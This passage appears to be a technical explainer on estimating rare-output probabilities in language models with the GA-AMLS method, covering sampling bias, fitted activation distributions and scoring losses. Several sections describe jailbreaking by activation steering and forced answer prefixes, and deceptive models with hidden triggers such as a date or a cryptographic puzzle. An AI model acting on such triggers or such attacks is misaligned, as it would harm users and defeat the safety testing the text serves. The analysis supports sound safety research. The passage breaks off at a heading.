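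After 898 more steps, the copy's margin could be almost anything above −3.5. If the next threshold is −2.6, the copy survives again with a margin of −2.2, but the algorithm discards it if its margin is −3.1.

### The gradient does not point towards failure

In this example the drift lowered the margin. GA-AMLS uses the gradient of the fitted distribution's log density, which contains no information about the target token. This gradient keeps the particles among activations that are typical under that distribution. ITGIS and MHIS instead use the gradient of the target's logit to guide sampling towards the target. GA-AMLS moves towards the failure by applying thresholds. The noise raises some particles' margins by chance, and the algorithm copies those particles and discards the rest.

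The margin's gradient is absent because, with a hard threshold, the margin affects only where the boundary lies. Above the threshold, the restricted density is $\pi$ times a constant, so its logarithm has the same gradient as $\log \pi$. Below the threshold, the density is zero.

Other rare-event methods do use the gradient of the system they study. Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation*, say this can help explore a rare event faster and more reliably, and that gradient-based MCMC can improve subset simulation. *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling* (2026) compares versions of a sampler with and without the gradient of the function that defines failure. In a test with an elliptical failure region, both versions captured the region's shape, but the version with the gradient concentrated its samples more sharply near the boundary,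 especially when there were few samples.

A similar change to GA-AMLS would add the margin's gradient to the drift. Once the algorithm has computed the logits and found the best rival, computing this gradient adds only about 1% to the compute needed to score a particle. The long-run distribution would stay the same as long as $\varphi$ in the acceptance ratio included the gradient. The change might still work badly, because the gradient shifts abruptly whenever a different rival becomes the best one. None of the three kinds of move that Parulekar and Liu compared uses this gradient.

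### What the tuning runs showed

Parulekar and Liu chose the type of move and the fitted distribution by comparing errors on 100 random tokens whose probabilities were between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, using the first four input distributions. Direct sampling can estimate probabilities this large, so a developer could do the same tuning on a new model without knowing the probability of any rarer event.

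To equalise the computation, they gave the random walk 1,500 steps per level and the gradient-based moves 750. The loss, which measures the size of the errors, was still a median of 2.10 times as high for the best random-walk setting as for the best Langevin setting. The middle half of these ratios lay between 1.88 and 2.92. This gap is much smaller than the contrast between 5 proposals and 400 would suggest. One likely reason is that even a random walk can move a fair distance in 1,500 steps.

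The choice of distribution mattered more. Replacing the Student-t distribution with a Gaussian, while leaving the other settings unchanged, multiplied the loss by a median of 5.12.

The third kind of move was the preconditioned variant that Srinivasan and colleagues proposed, which replaces the fixed step size with a matrix $G(u)$ that depends on the particle's position:

$$u' \sim \mathcal{N}\big(u + h\,G(u)^{-1}\nabla\log\pi(u),\; 2h\,G(u)^{-1}\big).$$

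A suitable $G$ makes steps short toward a nearby boundary and long in other directions, so the threshold rejects fewer of them. Whitening is a simpler correction of the same type that uses one matrix for the whole space. Parulekar and Liu found that the variant also beat the random walk, but that its improvement over the ordinary Langevin step did not justify the extra computation needed for $G$. Srinivasan and colleagues' theory for the variant assumes a convex region, so it does not apply directly here.

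The tuning events need only 8 to 13 levels, while the benchmark targets need 13 to 23. The tuning therefore tested the fitted distribution much closer to the recorded data than the benchmark does, and a distribution shape that works for probabilities of one in ten thousand may not work for one in a billion.

### Whether the estimate is unbiased

Parulekar and Liu describe GA-AMLS as unbiased if the activations follow the fitted distribution and the MCMC sampling is exact. They tested the second condition by measuring how quickly a particle's margin becomes unrelated to its earlier values. In the runs they show, this took about 9 to 13 steps, with acceptance rates close to 57%. On this evidence, 900 steps are plenty for exploring the region a particle can easily reach. But the margin is a single number, and some of the particle's 512 coordinates may change more slowly. The test also cannot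 detect a region that no particle has entered.

The published pseudocode fails to meet the conditions for unbiasedness in two further ways. First, the particles start as real activations, while every later level uses the fitted distribution. Bréhier and colleagues' proof of unbiasedness requires the starting points and all their replacements to come from the same distribution. Webb and colleagues could meet this requirement for the starting points because they chose the distribution of image changes themselves and could sample from it exactly.

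Let $p_\pi$ be the probability of the acceptance region under the fitted distribution, and let $L_1$ be the first threshold. Since $L_1$ is the 0.6 quantile of real activations' margins, the first factor in the product is 0.4. All the later factors together estimate the chance that a point from the fitted distribution is in the acceptance region, given that it is above $L_1$. Even with perfect MCMC and a very large population, the estimate therefore approaches

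$$0.4 \times \Pr_\pi[\,m_t \ge 0 \mid m_t \ge L_1\,] = p_\pi \times \frac{0.4}{\Pr_\pi[\,m_t \ge L_1\,]},$$

which is neither $p$ nor $p_\pi$ in general. If half of the fitted distribution lies above $L_1$, the result is $0.8\,p_\pi$. It can never be below $0.4\,p_\pi$, and it will be far above $p_\pi$ only if the fitted distribution is badly wrong about ordinary activations.

This makes GA-AMLS a biased estimator of $p_\pi$, but the goal is to estimate $p$, and using real data where it is plentiful may make GA-AMLS better at that. One could extend the use of real data to the fifth threshold, which about 670 of the 65,536 calibration activations would exceed. That is enough to measure the first factor of 1% to within about 4% without assuming any formula.

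The other departure is more serious. The pseudocode gives every coordinate a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1. A Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and unit scale has variance $\nu/(\nu-2)$, which is $5/3$ here, but whitening gives the calibration activations a variance of 1. The fitted distribution's standard deviation is therefore 29% too large in every direction, so the condition for unbiasedness can't hold even if the activations have exactly the assumed shape.

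How much this matters depends on the mean activation $\mu$. Because LayerNorm removes scale, the margin at $\mu + 1.29Au$ equals the margin at $0.775\mu + Au$. Widening the distribution by 29% therefore has the same effect as moving the mean 22.5% of the way towards zero, where the tips of all the cones meet. If $\mu$ were zero, there would be no effect. For a rare token, the mean lies outside the acceptance region, and the extra spread usually makes the region easier to reach, although it also gives rival tokens more chances to win.

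Rescaling the published distribution to unit variance can change the probability substantially. Suppose the model outputs the target when a single whitened coordinate exceeds 5. The probability is 0.0021 under the published distribution and 0.0007 after rescaling, a factor of three. If the model outputs the target only when twelve coordinates all exceed 1, the probabilities are $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$ and $1.7 \times 10^{-11}$, a factor of 76. Multilevel splitting would reproduce this error because it estimates probabilities under whatever distribution the MCMC steps are designed to sample from.

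Multiplying each coordinate by $\sqrt{3/5} \approx 0.775$ would correct the variance but might not improve the estimates. The assumption of independent coordinates may make joint extremes too rare, and the extra width could partly compensate for this. If the Gaussian used for comparison had unit variance, as is natural in whitened coordinates, the Student-t distribution was wider overall as well as heavier-tailed, so some of the 5.12-fold difference in loss may come from the extra width.

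## When the fitted distribution differs from the activations real text produces

A developer wants to know $p$, the probability that a real input's activation lands in the acceptance region, but GA-AMLS estimates $p_\pi$, the region's probability under the fitted distribution. The error of an estimate, measured in powers of ten, therefore splits into two parts:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\hat p}{p} = \underbrace{\log_{10}\frac{\hat p}{p_\pi}}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\log_{10}\frac{p_\pi}{p}}_{\text{mismatch}} .$$

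More particles and more MCMC steps reduce the sampling error but have no effect on the mismatch between the fitted distribution and real activations. If the true failure probability is $p = 10^{-8}$ and the probability under the fitted distribution is $p_\pi = 10^{-11}$, a perfect sampler returns $10^{-11}$, a thousand times too low.

### Sampling error or mismatch

To see how much of the error is random, Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets, including 24 that they picked because the first estimate had been far too low. For a typical target, the runs differed by at most about 26%. The errors varied much more between targets, by a factor of 5 in some settings and more than 1,000 in others, so averaging more runs would hardly reduce them.

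An error that repeats in every run could still come from the MCMC moves, if they always fail to reach the same region. But the mixing tests described earlier showed no sign of slow movement, and acceptance rates stayed near their target even in runs whose final estimates were more than a thousand times too low. Parulekar and Liu conclude that a mismatch between the fitted distribution and real activations is the more plausible cause. Their explanation seems right, though these tests cannot rule out a region that no particle reached.

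Because the fitted distribution has a formula, a more direct check is to draw independent points from it, without any MCMC, and count how many land in the acceptance region. Scoring a point takes about $5 \times 10^7$ arithmetic operations and a GA-AMLS estimate takes about $3 \times 10^{15}$, so one estimate uses as much computation as 60 million direct draws. The same draws can be used for every target token, so the computation that GA-AMLS uses on 256 tokens would be enough for about 15 billion draws, or 15 expected hits for a token with $p_\pi = 10^{-9}$. Comparing those counts with the GA-AMLS estimates would measure the sampling error alone.

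### How heavy the tails are

A distribution can have the same mean and covariance as the real activations and still be badly wrong about extreme values. Parulekar and Liu tested this by changing the degrees of freedom of the Student-t distribution. They took 12 target tokens from each of hex, colon and english, ran GA-AMLS once per token on the two-layer model, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. Colon and english barely responded to the change. The results for hex were very different:

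| Degrees of freedom | Chance that a coordinate exceeds 5 | Hex estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | about 0% (0 of 12) |
| 5 (the published setting) | 0.2% | 8% (1 of 12) |
| 10 | 0.03% | 50% (6 of 12) |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 0.00003% | 92% (11 of 12) |

The difference between one token and eleven is too large to be chance, but smaller differences are weak evidence with only 12 tokens. One failure in 12 is compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 38%, and zero failures are compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

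The test doesn't show that 3 degrees of freedom is the best choice, because it counts only underestimates. Heavier tails put more probability far from the mean, which raises the estimates for most rare tokens, including any that were already too high. The width of the distribution probably also changed. If the scale stayed at 1, as in the published pseudocode, the standard deviation was 1.73 with 3 degrees of freedom, 1.29 with 5, and 1 for the Gaussian.

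### Whether extremes occur together

The published distribution also treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu compared it with a multivariate Student-t distribution, in which extreme values tend to occur in several coordinates at once. The multivariate version multiplies a vector of independent normal numbers by a single random factor, while the published version uses a separate factor for each coordinate. Each individual coordinate has the same distribution in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of dependence.

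Assuming that coordinates are independent could by itself produce a thousandfold underestimate. With 5 degrees of freedom, the chance that two given coordinates both exceed 5 is $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$ if they are independent and $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ if they share a factor, a ratio of about 30. For three coordinates, the ratio is about 1,800. In the test, including the shared factor reduced the proportion of severe underestimates on hex from 8% to 0%, but this result covers only one token.

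On hex, the Gaussian failed for 11 tokens and the multivariate Student-t for none. If the mean activation were zero, the two would give exactly the same $p_\pi$, because LayerNorm would cancel a scale factor common to all the coordinates. The mean must therefore matter a great deal on hex. Presumably the average hex activation strongly favours hexadecimal characters, and another token can get the highest logit only when the deviation from the average is large enough to outweigh it. How often that happens depends on the overall length of the deviation, which a covariance matrix does not determine.

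The published distribution also depends on an arbitrary choice of whitening matrix. Any matrix $A$ with $AA^\top = \Sigma$ will do, and these matrices differ from one another by a rotation of the whitened coordinates. Rotating a whitened Gaussian or multivariate Student-t changes nothing, but the published distribution is a product of separate Student-t distributions, and rotating it gives a different distribution. Under the published distribution, a point lies more than 5 units out along a coordinate axis with probability 0.002. Along the diagonal, where all 512 coordinates contribute equally, the probability is about $6 \times 10^{-5}$, or 35 times lower. Two developers with the same data but different whitening software could therefore get different estimates for the same token.

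### Activations that no text produces

Each benchmark distribution allows a finite number of inputs, which produce finitely many activations. The fitted distribution is continuous, so it assigns those activations a total probability of zero. Once a particle has moved, it almost certainly doesn't match the activation of any input.

A mismatch between the fitted distribution and real activations does not by itself make the estimate wrong. For example, the number of heads in 20 coin tosses can be approximated by a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. This approximation gives 2.2% for 15 heads or more, close to the true 2.1%, even though nearly every number drawn from it is a fraction. For 20 heads it gives $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 11 times too high, and for 21 heads or more it gives $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$, although that event is impossible. A continuous approximation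 can therefore be accurate where there are many real values but inaccurate near the limits of what is possible.

An activation distribution can have such edges anywhere, because a model may compute one coordinate from another. Let $u_1$ be standard normal and $u_2 = (u_1^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both coordinates have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated, so whitening leaves them unchanged. Whenever $u_1$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, $u_2$ is negative. If the target wins only when $u_1$ is in that range and $u_2$ exceeds 1.5, then $p = 0$, but the published distribution gives 3.5%. The calibration activations would expose this error, because they would contain no hits when about 2,300 were expected. If the fitted distribution gave $10^{-8}$ instead, a sample without hits would be expected and would not reveal the error.

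The benchmark cannot measure how often this happens, because it contains no impossible events. But its reference runs identify many tokens that never ranked first in 4.3 billion inputs, so their probability is below $7 \times 10^{-10}$ with 95% confidence. Running GA-AMLS on a sample of these tokens and counting the estimates far above that limit would give a first measure of its false alarms.

### Evidence from steered activations

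Research on activation steering bears on whether behaviour in unreachable parts of activation space predicts behaviour on text. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change what it does. For instance, subtracting a "refusal" vector makes many chatbots comply with harmful requests. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any prompt could produce the same activations. (Liu also worked on GA-AMLS.)

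Researchers have proved that, almost surely, no prompt can reproduce the activations that steering produces. The set of all prompts is countable, so prompts produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space, and a generic shift from one of these points will not land exactly on another. This holds for random steering vectors and for the usual ones, which are differences between average activations on two sets of prompts. One can choose a vector to force a match at one token position, but the activations then diverge at the next.

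Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations in three chatbots with up to about a billion parameters. Their algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then moves to the second position, and so on. It recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. Taking the closest token at each position instead usually gave back the original prompt, which the model answered normally rather than as it did when steered.

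In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues compared two ways of getting a model to comply with harmful requests, steering its activations and putting examples in its prompt. They placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples.

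Their most relevant result for failure rates compares two versions of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight chatbot. On 572 harmful requests, forcing the answer to begin with the word "Here" made the standard version comply 93% of the time, and steering did so 99% of the time. The other version had gone through latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well even when someone disturbs its activations. Forcing the word never made this version comply, but steering still did 91% of the time. A model can therefore fail often when its activations are altered, even if its measured failure rate under one text attack is zero. A better text attack might have succeeded.

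Estimation requires only that real activations fall in the acceptance region about as often as the fitted distribution predicts, not the exact matches that the theorem rules out. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proof also doesn't cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, though an experiment with a heavily rounded model gave similar results. Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction, while GA-AMLS draws them from a distribution fitted to real ones, so GA-AMLS may stay closer to activations that text can produce, but nobody has measured how close.

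### Why not allow only reachable activations

The Alignment Research Center argues against fixing this mismatch by giving probability only to activations that some input produces, because doing so would defeat the method's purpose. A distribution over reachable activations corresponds to a distribution over inputs, so its estimate is the exact failure rate for those inputs. The estimate can be above zero only if the distribution includes a failing input.

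Suppose a model with $N$ possible inputs is equally likely to fail on none of them or on exactly one, and finding out which case holds is computationally infeasible. A sensible estimate of its failure rate is $1/(2N)$, the average of $0$ and $1/N$. An estimator that uses only reachable activations has to return zero unless it has found the failing input, so it needs the search that activation methods were supposed to avoid.

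Allowing activations that no input can produce causes a different problem. In the earlier example of a network that computes an answer twice and compares the results, the estimator predicts that the check will sometimes fail, although it never does. The Alignment Research Center suggests working with summary properties such as means and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution has all of them. Sampling in the last layer partly avoids the problem, because only LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix come afterwards, and neither can perform such a check. However, the last layer may still contain the result of an earlier check, in coordinates that the fitted distribution treats as independent.

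### A trigger missing from the calibration data

Suppose two models, A and B, are identical except that B has an extra mechanism in its early layers. On one input in ten million, this mechanism makes B output the target token. On all other inputs, the two models produce the same activations. A outputs the target token only through ordinary variation, with probability $10^{-11}$, while B outputs it with probability of about $10^{-7}$.

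With 65,536 calibration inputs, the expected number that activate the mechanism is 0.0066, so there is a 99.3% chance that none does. In that case both models have the same calibration activations, and therefore the same mean and covariance, as well as the same unembedding matrix. GA-AMLS uses nothing else, so with the same random numbers it returns the same estimate for both. The models' failure probabilities are $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-7}$, so that estimate must be wrong by a factor of at least 100 for at least one of them. An estimate of $10^{-9}$ would be wrong by a factor of 100 for both. QLD has the same limitation, as does any other method that uses only these activations and the unembedding matrix.

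Heavier tails don't solve this, because they raise the estimate for A as much as for B. The hex experiment therefore cannot show whether the tails are too thin or the calibration data missed a separate mechanism. A heavier-tailed distribution would reduce the number of severe underestimates in both cases.

Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves once it detects the year 2032 has a trigger of this kind. Good results on the benchmark are weak evidence about such models, because nobody trained the benchmark's transformers to contain hidden triggers. Those transformers' rare outputs may come mostly from unusual combinations of ordinary features, which suit extrapolation best.

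### Whether wider inputs would help

Wu and Hilton propose widening the input distribution to include unfamiliar inputs. The Alignment Research Center describes several ways to do this, such as adding noise to training inputs or having other AI systems modify them. With enough noise, every possible input has some probability, but most failing inputs will then be unrealistic.

How much a wider distribution helps GA-AMLS depends on how common it makes the trigger. If it raises the trigger's frequency from one in ten million to one in a million, there is still a 94% chance that no calibration input contains the trigger. If the frequency rises to one in a thousand, about 66 calibration inputs will contain it, but the model will output the target on all of them, so direct sampling is enough. Therefore, if a trigger leaves no trace in the activations until it is complete, a distribution wide enough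 to improve the fit also makes the trigger common enough for direct sampling to find.

Activation methods can gain more when a trigger has parts that appear separately. Suppose the model outputs the target only when three independent features are all present, and each is present on one input in 200, so the target's probability is one in eight million. Each feature appears in about 330 calibration inputs, but almost certainly none of those inputs contains all three. An estimator that learned the three frequencies and assumed independence would still get the right probability.

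Some triggers would be extremely unlikely even under a very wide distribution. The Alignment Research Center describes a deceptive model that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle because it expects someone to solve the puzzle eventually. Testers who cannot solve the puzzle cannot write the triggering input, and random noise would almost never produce it. A correct estimate of the failure probability under that distribution would therefore be negligible, yet the model would fail as soon as someone published the solution. To predict this failure, an estimate would have to take into account what the model expects to happen, as well as how it works.

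### A diagnostic, not a certificate

A certificate of safety would be a proven upper bound on $p$. Deriving one from $p_\pi$ requires a bound on the difference between $p$ and $p_\pi$. The standard general bound is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. The finite set of real activations has probability 1 under the true distribution and 0 under the fitted one, so the distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound is useless here.

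Looking only at the acceptance region instead gives the same bound as direct sampling, which is $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ when none of the 65,536 calibration inputs falls in that region. The example of models A and B shows why the fitted distribution can't lower this bound. A GA-AMLS estimate of $10^{-9}$ therefore relies on an assumption about the tails for the four or five orders of magnitude between the bound and the estimate.

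Parulekar and Liu likewise describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, to be combined with tests on real inputs and analysis of the particular deployment. A high estimate gives a developer a reason to look for text that triggers the failure. A low estimate means that ordinary variation, as the fitted distribution represents it, rarely leads to the target, but a separate mechanism could still lead to it.

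### Better distributions

One can replace the formula for the fitted distribution in GA-AMLS without changing the rest of the algorithm. The example with three features shows how much a better formula could help. After whitening, a feature that is present on one input in 200 has a value of about 14 when present and slightly below zero when absent. A Student-t variable with 5 degrees of freedom exceeds 14 only about 17 times in a million, roughly 300 times less often than the feature is present. If the target needs all three features at full strength, the published distribution gives an estimate about 27 million times too low, although the calibration data contain hundreds of examples of each feature. A distribution that reproduced the real shape of each coordinate would correct this error.

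Neural networks can fit more complicated distributions. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) introduces a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, that produces activations. Each training example mixes a real activation $z_0$ with random normal noise $\epsilon$ as $(1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction.

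GA-AMLS could not use this network directly, because its acceptance step needs the density of each activation, which takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model. One could instead move the particles in the space of starting noise, where the density is normal, and convert each proposal to an activation to find its margin. Each level would then take 36 million runs of the network, because there are 1.8 million proposals and each takes 20 generation steps to convert.

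Such a generator might also get the tails wrong. If the activation can change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the noise, the generated tails eventually fall off as fast as a Gaussian's, and the Gaussian did very badly on hex. Starting from heavier-tailed noise might help.

More training data would not be an efficient way to reveal a hidden trigger, either. A billion activations would include about 100 examples of a one-in-ten-million trigger, but after running the model a billion times to collect them, one could count those 100 failures directly. Standard training also does little to make a network represent such rare cases. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a hypothetical "lethality" feature, which could be important for predicting catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical activations. It regards finding a training objective sensitive to such features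 as a major open question.

### Earlier layers and the weights

The parts of a trigger can be visible in an early layer but not in the last. Suppose a trigger consists of three features that affect the output only through a neuron that activates when all three are present. When an input contains only one or two of them, the last layer may show no sign of them. Fitting a distribution to an earlier layer and running the rest of the model on sampled activations can activate the neuron, even if no calibration input contained all three features.

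Fitting the distribution at an earlier layer requires modelling the activations of the whole input, because attention combines information from all positions. For 33 tokens, that means 16,896 numbers instead of 512. Scoring each proposal also requires running all the remaining layers, which may react to unnatural activations in ways that never occur with text, including through consistency checks. Multilevel splitting would also struggle if the margin stayed flat until all three features were present, because it would not select particles with one or two of them over particles with none.

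Analysis of the weights could in principle reveal a mechanism that no sample has activated, but it is difficult to get from the mechanism to a probability. The Alignment Research Center considers a model that fails when its input satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so treating 100 clauses as independent gives $(7/8)^{100}$, or $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. This is the correct average over randomly chosen formulas, but it could be far too low if training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it. Computing the exact probability for an arbitrary formula is at least NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. The cumulant methods face the same difficulty with trained weights, which is why the Alignment Research Center wants to update its estimates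 throughout training.

### Checking the fit against real inputs

A developer can test part of the fit for each target token without knowing $p$. The estimated probability of passing the eighth threshold is $0.4^8$, or about 0.00066, so about 43 of the 65,536 calibration activations should have margins above it. If the real count is 5 or 400, the fitted distribution is wrong for that token, and the error will carry into the later levels. The check requires no more model runs because the calibration activations are already saved.

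With 65,536 activations, the check stops working at around the eleventh threshold, where the expected count falls below three. A target with an estimated probability of $10^{-9}$ has a dozen more thresholds after that. Running the model on ten million new inputs would extend the check by five or six thresholds. To check the rest, the developer has to search for real text that produces the target.

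## How estimates are scored when some of them are zero

Comparing estimators on the benchmark requires a loss, which assigns a penalty to an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ and can be averaged over many targets. The most familiar choice, squared error, is unsuitable for probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$ because the average depends almost entirely on the targets with the largest probabilities. An estimate that is 10% off at $p = 10^{-5}$ has a squared error of $10^{-12}$, about the same as an estimate a thousand times too high at $p = 10^{-9}$. Squared error also penalizes estimates of zero too lightly. An estimate of zero has a squared error of $p^2$, the same as an estimate of $2p$, while an estimate of $10p$ has a squared error of $81p^2$.

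Squaring the difference between the logarithms of $\hat p$ and $p$ solves the problem of scale, because a tenfold error then adds the same loss at every probability. But the logarithm is undefined when $\hat p$ is zero, and a forecaster can also lower this loss by reporting the wrong number.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$. The chance that the next input causes a failure is the average of the two, about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. With squared error in logarithms, the best number to report is $10^{-7}$, which is about five times lower. A developer who added up such estimates over many kinds of failure would expect only about a fifth of the failures that occur.

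Wu and Hilton scored their methods with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is proper and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1 .$$

The loss is zero when $\hat p = p$. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of $10 - 2.3 - 1 = 6.7$, and a tenfold overestimate gives $0.1 + 2.3 - 1 = 1.4$. For thousandfold errors, the gap widens to 992 for an underestimate and 5.9 for an overestimate. This asymmetry suits safety work if missing a real failure is worse than investigating a false alarm.

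As $\hat p$ approaches zero, $p/\hat p$ grows without limit, so an estimate of exactly zero receives an infinite score. A single zero among the benchmark's 5,926 targets makes the average infinite, so a method that returns one zero gets the same average as a method that returns only zeros.

### Correcting the estimates before scoring them

Wu and Hilton got around this by transforming each method's estimates before scoring them. They replaced every estimate $x$ with

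$$a x^c + b ,$$

choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ to make the Itakura–Saito loss as low as possible. Each method got its own constants on each distribution. To avoid scoring a target with constants fitted to that same target, they used leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the constants to all the other targets and then applies them to the one left out.

The constant $b$ turns zeros into positive numbers. If a method's estimates are always ten times too high, $a = 0.1$ corrects them. The exponent $c$ corrects errors that grow as $p$ gets smaller. If a method returns $10^{-8}$ when $p = 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-12}$ when $p = 10^{-8}$, then $c = 0.5$ and $a = 0.01$ recover both true values.

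A method that always returns zero ends up with the same estimate, $b$, for every target. The Alignment Research Center therefore treats the score of the best constant as the score of direct sampling. If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, the best constant is about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ and its average loss is 2.4.

Parulekar and Liu object that the correction requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in deployment. Calculating any loss on a benchmark requires the true probabilities, but this procedure also uses them to change the estimates, so the resulting score is for a corrected method that a developer could not run.

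One can reply that the fit measures how much information the raw estimates carry. Suppose one method's estimates are always exactly 100 times too high, while another's are ten times too high or ten times too low at random. Their raw losses are similar, at 3.6 and 4.05. After the fit, the first method's loss is zero, because its estimates are proportional to the true probabilities. The second method's loss falls but cannot reach zero, because no curve can remove random scatter. This difference is useful to a researcher choosing which method to develop further. It doesn't help a developer who has a single estimate of $10^{-7}$ and no reference values, because they can't tell whether to divide it by 100.

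A partial remedy would be to fit the correction on targets common enough to sample directly, such as those with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$ that Parulekar and Liu used to tune their method. This would work only if the same curve also fit much rarer targets.

### A loss that stays finite

Parulekar and Liu instead changed the loss so that it can score a zero directly. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss starts from a general recipe for proper scoring rules. Imagine moving along the number line from the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$. At each point $t$ on the way, add the distance from $p$ multiplied by a positive weight. With the weight $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$, the total is

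$$B_\varepsilon(p, \hat p) = \int_p^{\hat p} (t - p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt .$$

For an underestimate, both the distance and the direction of travel are negative, so the total is still positive.

Any positive weight gives a proper loss, meaning that a forecaster who is unsure of $p$ minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the average value, $\mathbb{E}[p]$. The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to $\hat p$ is $(\hat p - \mathbb{E}[p])(\hat p+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$, where the second factor is the weight. This derivative is negative when $\hat p$ is below the average and positive when it is above. The weight affects only how quickly the penalty rises on either side.

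Without the shift ($\varepsilon = 0$), $\alpha = 0$ gives half the squared error, and $\alpha = 2$ gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\int_p^{\hat p}\left(\frac{1}{t} - \frac{p}{t^2}\right)dt = \ln\frac{\hat p}{p} + \frac{p}{\hat p} - 1 .$$

For other values of $\alpha$, the penalty for a given relative error depends on the size of $p$. Substituting $t = pu$ and writing $r = \hat p/p$ gives

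$$B_0(p,\hat p) = p^{\,2-\alpha}\int_1^{r}(u-1)\,u^{-\alpha}\,du .$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, the factor in front is $\sqrt p$, so the penalty for the same relative error is 100 times as large at $p = 10^{-5}$ as at $p = 10^{-9}$. To cancel this factor, Parulekar and Liu multiply each target's penalty by $p^{\alpha-2}$ before averaging.

### Underestimates against overestimates

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much more an underestimate costs than an equally large overestimate. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to values of $t$ near zero, which lie on the path to an underestimate. After the rescaling, and still without the shift, tenfold errors cost:

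| $\alpha$ | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.405 | 40.5 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 | 100 |
| 4 | 284 | 0.162 | 1,750 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$ the integral works out to

$$2\sqrt r + \frac{2}{\sqrt r} - 4 ,$$

which stays the same if $r$ is replaced by $1/r$. The penalty is therefore symmetric for errors of any size.

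For any other $\alpha$, the ratio depends on the size of the error. At $\alpha = 2$ it is 4.8 for tenfold errors but only 1.6 for twofold errors, and it approaches 1 as errors become very small. To choose $\alpha$, a developer can decide on the smallest error that matters and how much worse an underestimate of that size should be than an overestimate of the same size. Parulekar and Liu show that exactly one value of $\alpha$ gives the desired ratio, and the developer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

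Parulekar and Liu point out that rescaling by $p^{\alpha-2}$ still leaves the average loss lowest when every estimate equals the true probability, because the weights do not depend on the estimates. But a forecaster who is unsure of $p$ no longer does best by reporting its average value, because the weight varies with the true value. If $p$ is equally likely to be $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, the lower value has ten times the weight at $\alpha = 1.5$, and the best estimate is $10^{-7}$. Squared error in logarithms causes the same distortion. At $\alpha = 2$ the weight is 1 for every target and the distortion disappears.

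### Giving rarer events more weight

A third parameter, the rarity premium $\gamma$, multiplies each target's penalty by a further $p^{-\gamma}$. At $\gamma = 0$, a given relative error receives the same penalty for all targets, apart from the effect of the shift. At $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is 10,000 times as large at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. If the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, those between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ then carry about 90% of the total weight, and at $\gamma = 2$ they carry about 99%.

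Those targets also have the noisiest reference probabilities, but the noise adds little to the penalty. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the 48% error typical of references near $10^{-9}$ adds between 0.08 and 0.22, depending on its direction, compared with 2.96 for a tenfold error. The noise can distort the weights more, because they are calculated from the same references. At $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 2$, a target whose reference is half its true probability counts four times as much as it should.

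Parulekar and Liu suggest these settings:

| Purpose | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods, with errors in both directions treated alike | 1.5 | 0 |
| Overseeing the safety of a product without too many false alarms | 1.7–2.2 | 0 |
| Testing estimates of the rarest events | 1.5–2.5 | 0.5–1 |
| Auditing for catastrophic risks, where many false alarms are acceptable | 3–6 | 1–2 |

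The choice affects which estimator comes out ahead, since symmetric penalties tend to favour GA-AMLS and heavy penalties for underestimates favour QLD.

### What a zero costs

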